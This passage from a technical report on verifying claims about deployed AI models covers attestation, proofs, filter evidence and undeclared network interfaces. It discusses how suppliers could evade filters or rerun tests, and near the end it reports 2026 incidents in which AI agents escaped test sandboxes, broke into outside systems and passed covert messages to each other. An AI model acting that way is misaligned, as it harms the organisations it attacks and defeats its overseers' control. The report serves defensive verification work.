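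Keeping the questions secret from the supplier is an advantage over evaluation by zero-knowledge proof, where whoever produces the proof has to hold both the weights and the questions. In Luck and colleagues' work, a dishonest provider could certify a bad model because it knew the audit data in advance, whereas here the supplier never sees the test data. However, the hospital sees only a hash of the test, so it has to trust that the auditor and the regulator, who agreed on the test beforehand, chose a good one.

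A supplier could still repeat the test until it gets a good score. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three machine configurations. Its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%. They attribute the differences to random sampling of the answers. With a pass mark of 52%, one of the three runs would have passed. Because the auditor has to upload its questions again for each new TEE, it can count the attempts, and it should publish that count with the score.

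Memory limits forced the team to test a compressed version of the model with 4-bit weights, so the system can issue a separate report that this version came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a supplier could then deploy the full model and present the test of the compressed one as a valid approximation. But the full 16-bit model scored 58.9%, well above the compressed one. A report that one file came from another doesn't show that the two behave alike, so a hospital that uses the full model should ask for a test of that model.

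The prototype was also slow, because it ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper reports a factor of 21.7, which is the cost of an ordinary CPU relative to a GPU. The enclave multiplies that cost by a further 2.2.

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. The PAL\*M results suggest this was too pessimistic. On an Intel TDX virtual machine with one H100, an MMLU evaluation of the same 8-billion-parameter model took 7.9 minutes, including about 12 seconds for hashing and signing. This comparison leaves out the slowdown from the TEE itself, which is usually a few percent.

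### Signed statements about data, training and answers

Laminator uses a separate enclave for each kind of statement. One computes statistics about a training dataset, such as the ratio of men to women. Another trains a model and signs hashes of the data, the settings and the trained model. A third measures a model's accuracy, fairness or resistance to adversarial inputs, and a fourth signs a model's individual answers. The verifier keeps a list of the kinds of statements each enclave may sign. If the accuracy enclave signs a claim about training data, the verifier rejects it even though the signature is valid.

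Statements that refer to the same hash can be combined, like proofs that refer to the same commitment. Suppose a testing body certifies that the file with hash t is its standard medical test. The accuracy enclave signs a statement that the model with hash m scored 96% on t, and the answer enclave signs one that m gave answer y to prompt x. A verifier can conclude that y came from a model that scored 96% on the standard test, even though no single party vouched for the whole claim.

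Duddu and colleagues tested the design on Intel's SGX with models of up to 15 million parameters. Training data for large language models often doesn't fit in the TEE's memory and has to stay on the host's disk. If the measured program hashed the whole file before training, the host could change a record after it was hashed but before it was used.

PAL\*M hashes each record as the training process reads it. Training reads records in random order, and the method used to update boot registers would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a **multiset hash**, which multiplies the records' hashes together modulo a large prime, so the order doesn't affect the result.

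Suppose three records have the hashes 12, 45 and 78, and the prime is 101. Then 12 × 45 × 78 = 42,120, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 101. Multiplying the hashes in any other order gives the same remainder.

Because the product of the hashes doesn't depend on their order, the host could swap records without changing it. For example, the host could return record 3 when training requests record 2, and return record 2 when training later requests record 3. This would change the order in which the model trains on the data, which can bias the result. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record together with its requested position. Record 3 returned at position 2 then has a different hash, so the product changes.

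This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record. Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, took 425 minutes instead of 401. The relative slowdown is much larger for quick operations. Computing word statistics for the same books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but their tables give the extra time as a share of the total time with PAL\*M. Relative to the time without PAL\*M, which is the usual measure, a 50-prompt chat with the Llama model took 13% longer (256 seconds instead of 227), and a single prompt took about three times as long (43 seconds instead of 15). Nearly all of the extra time was spent hashing the 15-gigabyte model, which took about 27 seconds in both cases. A supplier that hashes the weights once at start-up and then prevents any change to them could avoid most of this extra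 time. Producing the signed evidence took less than a second.

For the identity clause, PAL\*M's report covers the prompt, the answer, the weights and a hash of the tokeniser, the component that converts text into numbers. With zkGPT, somebody has to check that conversion separately. In a chat, PAL\*M's report also includes a hash of the whole conversation, which the hospital can compare with its own record. Without that hash, the supplier could insert hidden earlier messages that steer the answer.

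Attestation also covers the actual run, including its floating-point arithmetic and random sampling, so an honest supplier doesn't have to serve a special integer model. But a supplier could generate ten attested answers to a prompt and forward the one it likes best. To prevent this, the measured program would have to sign only one answer for each of the hospital's nonces.

### Showing that a filter ran

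Proof-of-Guardrail addresses the filter clause. The intended setting is a developer who offers an AI agent, a system in which a language model can use tools, as a chat service. The developer says that a filter checks everything the agent does, but it won't reveal the agent's instructions. Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves:

1. The enclave image contains a small Linux system, the filter and the wrapper program. The hardware measures all of it before it starts.
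2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent. No measurement covers the agent, so its instructions stay secret.
3. The agent can reach a language model only through a relay inside the wrapper. The relay applies the filter to inputs, tool calls and answers.
4. For a prompt x and answer r, the wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and requests a report, which contains d and the measurement of the image.
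5. The user compares the measurement with that of the published wrapper, recomputes d and checks Amazon's signature.

If the checks succeed, the user knows that the published wrapper handled this prompt and answer and that the agent ran behind it, but learns nothing else about the agent.

Jin and colleagues simulated attacks by changing the filter's code, a byte of the report or the answer, and verification detected the change in all 210 attempts. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work, but the agent may be a more serious threat. OpenClaw agents can run commands, and an agent that finds a flaw in the wrapper could bypass the filter from inside the enclave without changing any measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only text instructions, not code, after the measurement.

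In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the agent itself requests the report, and the hash is weaker because it covers only the answer. In a hospital, a report for "Yes, give the full dose" would be equally valid for any question about any drug. The hospital should insist that the hash include the prompt and, preferably, the hospital's own request number.

#### What the measured filter depended on

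The tested system called outside services for every model. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The safety filter used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to many companies' models. The report is therefore evidence that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the reply, but not that Llama Guard produced the reply. Although the wrapper can check that it has connected to the real OpenRouter, the user has to trust OpenRouter to run the right model. A supplier could avoid relying on OpenRouter by running the filter model inside the TEE and including its weights in the report.

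Llama Guard makes many mistakes even when it runs as intended. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, it caught 54% of the unsafe examples (its recall), and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. So if the supplier's system produced 100 unsafe answers like those in the test, about 46 would reach clinicians, each with a valid report that the filter had checked it.

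A dishonest developer can go further and deliberately evade the filter. The filter has to be public for users to verify it, so the developer can test unsafe answers on its own copy until it finds wording that gets through, then instruct the agent to use that wording. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to present proof that a filter ran as proof that the agent is safe. They recommend that users accept only filters that the research community regards as best practice.

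#### What the filter evidence costs

Running inside the enclave added 25 to 38% to response and filtering times. For example, a Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. These delays would matter little to a clinician who already waits a few seconds for an answer.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour rather than $0.0104, which is 18.5 times as much but a difference of only about $130 a month. The developer had to rent a larger machine because Nitro keeps the whole image in memory. These prices don't include running a language model, because the outside services did that.

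### Private inference services

The largest deployments of attested AI are instead meant to prevent the company running the servers from reading users' requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute process requests from people's devices, and Meta's Private Processing does the same for WhatsApp. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference in trusted virtual machines. Jin and colleagues group this design with other work on keeping inputs, training data and weights secret.

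In a service like this, the user's device has to check what software will receive the request and whether that software could store it or pass it on. The attestation report has to cover the server software and the key that encrypts the request, but it doesn't have to identify the model. If the software loads its weights from a separate file, the company could replace the model with a cheaper one that has never passed a safety test without weakening the evidence about privacy.

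Attestation can also provide evidence of compliance without protecting privacy. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer can read every prompt and answer, because it normally relays messages between the user and the agent. A hospital that bought such a system would have evidence that the filter ran, but the developer could still read any patient data in the messages.

The hospital wants both, so it should ask separately which software can read a prompt and which model and filter handled it. The two aims fit together fairly well in one respect, because a supplier that can't read prompts outside the TEE has to filter them inside it, where the hardware can measure the filter. Schnabl and colleagues' design for serving users also pursues both aims, with encrypted prompts and a fresh virtual machine for each session. Anyone can rebuild and inspect the system's software, and they compare this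 openness with that of Apple's system.

### Overhead on current GPUs

Most of the systems above ran small models, and the supplier's model probably needs several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid tested larger models on a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on. Nvidia published its own figures for the newer B300 in July 2026.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss of speed | Source |
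|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 B200 | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving the same model | 8 B200 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | 8 B200 | 10 to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a 397-billion-parameter model | B300 server | 1.0 to 7.5% | Nvidia |

In Nvidia's table, the median performance loss from confidential inference was 3.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Only two combinations reached the 98% of normal performance that Nvidia gives as its headline figure ("up to 98%"). Nvidia's results are slightly worse than the outside ones, although the models and GPUs differ. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of Nvidia but may have an interest in the results. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

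The losses come from communication, not from the model's arithmetic. In confidential mode, each command to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sends about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and confidential mode made it 2.4 times slower. When they bundled the commands into one, the slowdown was only 4%. The delay per command partly explains why untuned standard serving software can lose 30 to 40% of its speed. In training, the loss comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which is also why spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs increases the overhead.

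### How many GPUs one attested system can cover

One attested virtual machine can now use eight GPUs. Nvidia supports this on B200 and B300 servers, with encrypted links between the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid confirmed through measurements that it works. Nvidia also offers an eight-GPU mode for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, from CUDA 12.8 onwards.

Some of the governance literature is out of date about the technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring AI developers, verifying their claims and enforcing rules. Relying on an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues, Ansari writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support several GPUs at once, and concludes that TEEs suit checks on a single GPU. Confidential computing now does support several GPUs at once.

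This correction matters a lot for the hospital, because it means a supplier can serve a very large model from one attested machine. Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, and a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The correction matters much less for training, because the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, and Ansari is still right that attestation can't cover a whole run of that size.

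Ansari rates workload attestation on AI chips as "requires R&D", a category for ideas without working prototypes. One of his examples is a developer proving that a particular safety evaluation produced a particular result, but Attestable Audits and PAL\*M are both working prototypes of that. However, his rating applies to "governance-grade" deployment, which has to withstand tampering by the developer itself. The rating seems fair by that standard, given what Chuang and colleagues did with second-hand equipment. Ansari argues that hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras do, rather than make it impossible.

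The limit of eight GPUs may not last. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin generation as the third to support confidential computing, and VentureBeat has covered encryption across a whole Rubin rack, which holds 72 GPUs. A verifier shouldn't assume that a single attested system spans the rack until the supplier can produce evidence from such a system.

### Evidence for the first three clauses

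None of the four systems supports the identity, test and filter clauses together, but the supplier could combine their methods on one eight-GPU machine. The measured image would contain the inference server, the weight loader and the code that applies filter G. At start-up, the loader would hash the weights of M and of any model that G uses. For each request, the server would run M, pass its draft answer to G and sign the answer only if G allows it. The report would cover the hospital's nonce, the conversation, the answer and both sets of weights.

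The hospital would check the model's identity by comparing the hash of M's weights with the one it agreed to. It could use the same hash to find the public log entry with the test score. If the auditor tested M without the filter G, however, the score would describe unfiltered answers. The filter could improve the score by blocking harmful answers or worsen it by blocking correct ones. To get a score for the product, an auditor should test M and G together.

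The filter clause would hold for each answer that arrives with a valid report, as long as the hospital's software discards any answer without one. The server should sign the exact text that G checked, because translating or shortening the answer afterwards could change its meaning. If the supplier runs G on a second machine, the hospital needs reports from both machines, linked by a hash of the draft answer.

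On the published figures, attestation would slow the service by a few percent, and each signed report would take up to a second more. FlashProve would need 70 to 95 extra GPUs for each GPU in use. The hospital would have to trust the reviewer who read the measured code and anyone with physical access to the server. The evidence would cover only requests that went through that server, not answers the supplier produced elsewhere.

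## Why neither method proves the absence of unmeasured interfaces

On the eight-GPU machine, attestation could give the hospital fairly good evidence for the identity, test and filter clauses. To accept the closure clause, which says the system has no outside connection except the hospital's, the hospital would have to rule out every **unmeasured interface**, meaning any route for data or commands into or out of the system that the evidence doesn't cover. Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof can rule them out. A short argument shows that this limit applies to evidence of any kind, so better chips and faster provers won't remove it.

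### The argument in steps

1. Let S be the supplier's system, and let V(S) be everything the verifier receives from it, including reports, certificates, proofs, answers and the times at which they arrive.
2. The verifier applies a rule to V(S) and accepts or rejects. The rule can be as strict as the verifier likes, but it has only V(S) to work with.
3. Let S′ be the same system with one more interface, whose use changes nothing in V.
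4. Then V(S′) = V(S), so the rule gives the same verdict on both systems.

Nonces and signatures differ from one run to the next, so V(S) is a probability distribution over what the verifier might receive. If V(S) and V(S′) are the same distribution, the rule accepts S′ with the same probability as the honest system S. Follow-up questions don't help, because the verifier bases each question on the replies so far, and both systems give replies with the same probabilities.

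The evidence can still change what the hospital should believe. Suppose the hospital starts with a 10% suspicion that the supplier has an undeclared connection, made up of 6% for a connection opened by the server's own software and 4% for one the evidence doesn't cover, such as a separate modem. A reviewer then reads release 12 of the software and finds no such connection, and the server's report matches release 12. If the hospital fully trusts both the reviewer and the report, it can rule out the first possibility. The chance of a connection the evidence doesn't cover becomes 4 in 94, or about 4.3%. Further matching reports won't lower that figure, because they don't cover such a connection either.

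The argument depends on step 3, and many interfaces don't meet its condition. If an extra connection requires a change to the measured software, or slows the answers enough for the verifier to notice, V changes and a suitable rule can catch it. For an interface that does meet the condition, the verifier can either get further evidence that depends on the interface, so that V(S′) no longer equals V(S), or assume that the interface isn't there. The assumption may be reasonable, for example because a trusted company guards the building, but the proof or report doesn't support it.

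People who verify arms-control treaties face the same problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that a state can show it has an AI capability by using it, but has no comparably easy way to show that it lacks one. It can give a credible account of one research team's work, but can hardly demonstrate that no other team is doing forbidden work. Verification therefore tends to start with declared sites and objects, where claims are specific enough to check, and inspectors look separately for omissions. The supplier's attested server is a declared object, but the closure clause is mostly about undeclared ones.

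### What a proof and a report leave out

The relation behind the identity clause involves only the recipe f, the prompt x, the answer y, the published commitment and the supplier's hidden witness w (the weights and the commitment's random number). None of these represents a network card, so whether the relation holds does not depend on what the machine is connected to.

A proof system is zero-knowledge if there is a **simulator**, an algorithm that can produce convincing imitations of real proofs without knowing w. The simulator gets some advantage that a real prover lacks, such as the setup secret, since otherwise anybody could forge proofs. If a verifier could detect a modem by studying a proof that the supplier made in the normal way, it would reach the same conclusion from the simulator's imitation, even though the simulator has had no contact with the supplier's machine. So the proof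 can't contain any usable information about the modem.

The supplier could try to include the connections in the relation by adding a list L to the witness and requiring L to have exactly one entry, the hospital's connection. The proof would then show that the supplier knows a list with one entry. The supplier could produce this proof even if the machine had three connections, because the circuit checks the list the supplier typed in and has no access to the machine.

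An attestation report is more closely tied to the machine than a zero-knowledge proof is, but it covers only what the hardware or the measured code recorded. In the toy boot chain, the register's final value is 11 whether or not the supplier has a second server.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that attestation tools verify where a GPU workload came from and whether it is isolated, but not how anyone actually uses the hardware. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists network connectivity between applications among the things its design for confidential containers leaves out.

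### Kinds of interface that the evidence can miss

The simplest case is a second copy of the model. The supplier keeps the weights on an ordinary server elsewhere and sells access to other customers without filter G, while the attested machine works exactly as before. The closure clause is still true if "the system" means the attested machine, but false if it means model M, as a regulator worried about misuse probably intends, because the second server is another interface to the model.

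Unmeasured software can also handle the prompts before they reach the attested machine, or the answers after they leave it. If the hospital binds the report to its connection properly, nobody between the two ends can read the traffic, but the software that encrypts the prompts and decrypts the answers still has access to the text. Suppose this software is a plug-in that the supplier also provides for the hospital's records system. It could send copies of the prompts and answers to another company, and the server's reports would be no different.

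A typical server also has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely, often through its own network port. Network cards and storage drives run their own firmware too. Most of this lies outside the TEE's trust boundary, so the virtual machine's report doesn't cover it. If the TEE's protection works, the controller can interrupt the service but can't read a prompt, which may be all the hospital needs for confidentiality. Taken literally, however, the closure clause is false for any server with a working management port, so an honest supplier probably shouldn't have signed it.

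#### Tools that call other services

A hospital may approve a search tool so that a clinician can have the model search the medical literature. This connection is then declared, but the company that runs the tool may pass each query on to others. The measured wrapper in Proof-of-Guardrail similarly depended on an outside gateway for its filter model.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) proposed a rule for such cases. He considered a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. He called a program restricted in this way "confined". If a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. The hospital has to apply the rule again to whatever the search tool calls, and continue until it trusts or has confined every remaining service.

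Lampson also explained why leaks are harder to deal with than bad work. If the service does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong outputs as evidence to claim compensation. If the service leaks the data, "there will generally be no indication" that anything has happened. The hospital faces the same difference between the identity and closure clauses. A wrong answer from a substituted model reaches the hospital, where somebody might notice it, but copying a prompt leaves the hospital's records unchanged.

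#### Covert channels

Lampson sorted leaks into three categories. The service may write to storage that an outsider can read, either at once or later. It may use a channel that has a legitimate purpose, such as the bill, which the service's owner has to see. Or it may use a **covert channel**, which nobody designed to carry information, such as its effect on how fast the rest of the system runs.

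Covert channels are hard for attestation to address because measured code can behave as reviewed and still have effects that an outsider can observe. A supplier that owns the building can see how busy the server is, how much power it draws, and the size and timing of its encrypted messages. A reviewer can look for code that deliberately encodes data in these signals, and the measurement then shows that the machine started with the reviewed code. But these signals can also reveal information unintentionally. For example, a long answer takes longer to write than a short one, so the timing reveals something about the answer.

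Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient, but he considered it quite impractical because it rules out even routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He proposed instead to let the customer determine what goes into each channel. The hospital could require every answer to take the same time and fill the same number of bytes, which would mean delaying and padding most of them. If that is too inefficient, Lampson suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry.

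Whether a leakage limit is low enough depends on the size of the secret. Suppose the supplier's server gives 10,000 answers a day and the hospital can limit leakage to one bit per answer. Copying a 400-gigabyte model through that channel would take more than 800,000 years, so the weights are safe. But identifying one diagnosis from a list of 70,000 takes only 17 bits, so the same channel could reveal the diagnoses of more than 500 patients a day.

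### Blocking network access with measured code

One reply is that the measured software can itself restrict network access. The image builder includes only one network driver and adds a rule that this driver may send only data encrypted for the hospital. If the supplier starts an image without the rule, the measurement changes and the verifier rejects the image. V(S′) therefore differs from V(S) for a connection opened by the server's own software, and the hospital gets evidence that the connection isn't there.

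This evidence covers the **measured boundary**, meaning everything whose state the reports describe. Within it, the hospital can conclude that the reviewed software doesn't send prompts or answers to anyone else. But the software can't block all traffic, because it has to receive prompts, and the supplier's host machine carries that traffic and can see its size and timing.

The conclusion also needs several assumptions about the hardware and the code:

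- The host and its devices can't read or change protected memory in the processor or the GPU, or the data that passes between them.
- Nobody outside the chip has its signing key, because otherwise the report could be a forgery.
- Debug mode is off, and no migration agent can move the virtual machine's contents to a machine with different rules.
- The reviewed code has no flaw that lets somebody get around the rule, and no command that changes the rule later without leaving a record.

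Chuang and colleagues' attacks on Intel machines show that the first two assumptions can fail when an adversary has physical access to the hardware. The last assumption depends on the quality of the review, and Nvidia lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its architecture doesn't address.

The software doesn't need a complete list of the machine's devices to keep prompts confidential. A virtual machine can use only the devices that the host presents to it, so it can't send a prompt to a modem that it can't detect. If the memory protection and the encryption hold, the modem can't read the prompt either.

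The value of this evidence depends on why someone wanted the closure clause. If the hospital mainly fears that the server will pass patient data to outsiders, a reviewed image that blocks other connections nearly addresses that concern, as long as the supplier doesn't have physical control of the server. If the regulator fears that people will use M without filter G, the blocking rule helps little, because it restricts only the code that contains it, and people could run another copy of the weights on an ordinary server without that code.

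### Releasing the key only to attested code

Controlling who can decrypt the weights looks like a way to deal with that other server. Nvidia describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a service called a key broker.
2. The machine that is going to run the model sends its attestation evidence to the broker.
3. The broker releases the key only if the evidence passes verification.
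4. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory, so the host never sees them unencrypted.

If nobody else can decrypt M, every output of M must have come from the reviewed software, with its filter and network rule. The hospital would then have evidence about the whole model, not just one server.

This inference is valid only if no other usable copy of the weights exists. The supplier trained M, so at some point it had the weights unencrypted, and encrypting a file creates a new file without destroying the original. Let S′ be the supplier's system plus an unencrypted backup on a disk. The broker receives the same requests and releases the same keys with or without the backup, so its records can't show whether the backup exists. If the supplier runs the broker, it doesn't need a backup, because it can give the key to any machine.

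Nvidia designed the process for a company that wants to run its model on somebody else's servers and is afraid that the operator will steal the weights. That company knows what other copies it has made and has good reason to protect them. Here the model's owner makes the claim that needs checking, and key release doesn't restrict what the owner does with its own copies.

Exclusivity works much better for a secret created inside the TEE, such as a signing key that the machine generates at start-up. If the key never leaves the TEE, the hospital can conclude that every answer signed with it came from the reviewed software, but not that every answer from M did.

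The supplier could try to ensure that the finished weights exist only inside the TEE by doing the final round of training there. But it would still have the weights from just before that round. It could probably repeat the training on an ordinary server and get a model that behaves much the same, even if the hashes differed.

### A proof for every answer

The hospital could also ask for a proof with every answer. Suppose it receives 10,000 answers in March, each with a valid proof that M produced it and G passed it. The system may have given another 2,000 answers to other people without any proof, and the hospital would still have the same 10,000 valid proofs.

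This matters to a regulator who must decide whether the product is safe for everyone, though it may not matter to a hospital that refuses answers without proofs.

It helps a little if the measured code numbers its answers in sequence and includes each number in what it signs. If the server gave an answer to somebody else between two of the hospital's, the hospital would see the numbers jump from 5,000 to 5,002. The verifier would also have to know about restarts, because a restarted server might begin again at 1. With those precautions, V depends on whether anyone else used the server, which it didn't with the bare proofs, but the numbers still don't count answers from a different server.

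Harack and colleagues suggest another kind of bookkeeping, which relies on computing power being limited. The more of it a prover can account for, the less is left for undeclared work. If the supplier's GPUs can generate at most 100 million tokens a day and the signed answers account for 90 million, those GPUs can have generated at most 10 million more. This bound applies only to the GPUs that the verifier knows about. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a state could produce chips in secret, and a company could hide extra capacity more easily, by renting it.

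Checking that the spare capacity is idle would be better still. Monfared and colleagues tested a way to estimate whether a GPU is idle without trusting the GPU or the computer that contains it. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle that includes a fresh random value and times the reply. A GPU that is busy with another job should take longer, so the verifier averages the time over many rounds and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose an idle GPU solves a puzzle in 0.4 seconds and the threshold is 0.5 seconds. A hidden job that takes half of the GPU's capacity might raise the average to about 0.8 seconds, and the GPU would fail the check.

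Unlike a proof or a standard attestation report, the method gives the verifier evidence that depends on the hidden activity. However, Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The puzzles also use power and compete with the hospital's own requests for the GPU, and the verifier can send them only to declared GPUs.

### Test environments that were not isolated

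The argument so far shows that an unmeasured interface could exist, not that one is likely. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how often people are wrong about isolation, even when they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers were testing the hacking ability of AI agents in environments they believed they had cut off from the internet. These were not failures of attestation, because the isolation depended on network settings and access controls, not signed hardware reports.

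In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open.

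Neither company knew about the connection until the review. The earliest incident dated from April, so the mistake went unnoticed for about three months. In May, either Anthropic or Irregular could have signed a closure clause for the test environment in good faith, and the clause would have been false.

The review was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which was again caused by a misconfigured environment, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Even a company looking for this particular fault,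 with full access to its own records, needed more than one search to find the cases.

OpenAI's incident had a different cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had turned off internet access for many of its test environments but let the models install software packages through an internal service, which had its own internet access to download them. The models found flaws in the service that let them reach the internet, and they also used it to leave messages for one another. Lampson's rule about called programs covers this kind of interface, a permitted tool that reaches further services. The messages are an example of his storage category, because one program could write them and another could read them.

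According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, but they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and these were often unreliable. They also report that their data omitted a small fraction of the relevant communication and that the agents had used other, less important message boards. This fits Lampson's doubt that anyone can list every channel.

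The isolation also changed over time. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the package service in early July after an outage. This cleared the messages, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. OpenAI says one internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant it was. When a system actively looks for ways out, a true closure claim might become false within hours, even if nobody at the company changes anything.

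Some incidents of this kind do not show that isolation failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own cases from one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August. In that test a model also took unauthorised actions on the internet, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The hospital can't estimate its own risk from these cases, because the models were running without some of the usual safeguards and their task was to break into computers, while the supplier's model answers clinicians' questions. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are those in which a model broke into something. They don't give the failure rate for isolation, because other runs may have had an open connection that the model never used. But the misconfiguration didn't depend on what the model was doing, and a hospital's supplier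 could make the same mistake.

Attestation of the test machines might not have revealed Anthropic's open connection. If the error was in network equipment outside the measured software, it would not have changed the attestation reports. If it was in the measured software, the measurement would have matched a reference value taken from the same faulty image, unless a reviewer had spotted the error first. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both would have produced evidence that depended on whether the connection was open.

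## Adding evidence about the boundary and wording the claim

The supplier can't prove the closure clause, but it can let other people look for connections that its proofs and attestation reports don't cover. They can record the traffic on the server's cables, inspect the building, count the chips and check what the chips spend their time on. Most published designs for such checks assume an arms-control agreement between rival governments. A hospital needs much less, but it can borrow parts of these designs.

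### Recording traffic without reading it

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. If an inspector puts one on every cable that leaves the supplier's server, any message to an undeclared address will appear in the record. But the supplier won't want an outsider to hold copies of everything its customers send.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. The tap sends the verifier only hashes of the cluster's traffic. The supplier stores the traffic, and the verifier can later ask for any part of it and check that part against its hash. An optical splitter gives the supplier a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the supplier can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking its data.

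The device also removes some places where the supplier could hide a message. For example, many internet connections start with a sequence number that has to be unpredictable, because otherwise attackers could hijack the connection. The number therefore can't come from a fixed rule, but if the supplier's server picks it, the supplier can hide data in it. In this design, the supplier and the verifier generate the number together with a coin-flip protocol, and the device writes it into the packet.

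Data hidden in the content of messages can still get through. For example, a server might encode it in the last digits of a GPU temperature reading. Cankaya and colleagues rely on rules about what may leave the building to deal with such cases. They also assume that somebody monitors the building to ensure all traffic passes through the tap, and they don't address undeclared computers elsewhere. The device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

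The hospital's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, so a tap on the cable would record only ciphertext. For encrypted links, Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the supplier store the session keys so that a checking facility can decrypt the traffic later. But anyone who obtained those keys and the stored traffic could read the patient data. The hospital might prefer a simpler tap that records only where packets go and how many there are. This tap would reveal a connection to another company, as long as the connection used the tapped cable.

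### Separating the record from the check

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds taps like these into a complete system. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and it asks readers to point out its mistakes. In this system the taps run all the time and only hash. Deciding whether a computation broke a rule is much more complicated, so that happens later, on a small random sample:

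1. The tap hashes all traffic into and out of a group of AI servers, without interpreting it. Both sides receive the hashes.
2. The supplier stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the request or answer that each run of hashes belongs to.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The supplier enters the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own building. There are at least three of these computers, from different sources: one that the supplier trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
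5. Each computer compares the data with the hashes and the manifest, re-runs the model and applies the rule, such as "this answer passed filter G".
6. If the computers agree, the verdict leaves the isolated area. The data stays inside.

A tap that only hashes has very little software to attack. Keeping the records also lets a regulator check old answers with tests developed later, so a supplier that wants to cheat has to anticipate those tests.

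If the supplier can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, since the manifest may be false or a machine may have made an error. Cankaya worries that the checks will lose their deterrent effect if the supplier can blame every mismatch on a fault, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. The two sides therefore need to measure how often honest faults occur and agree in advance how to investigate them.

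The re-run also has to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya claims this is possible without slowing the service much if the supplier records the type of GPU, the exact weights, how it split the model across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size (how many requests the GPUs processed together). Only the batch size changes while the service is running. If the model picks words at random, the re-run presumably needs the random seed too. The evidence is Cankaya's own emulator, an unoptimised proof of concept demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters. Someone would have to test it on a model the size of the supplier's.

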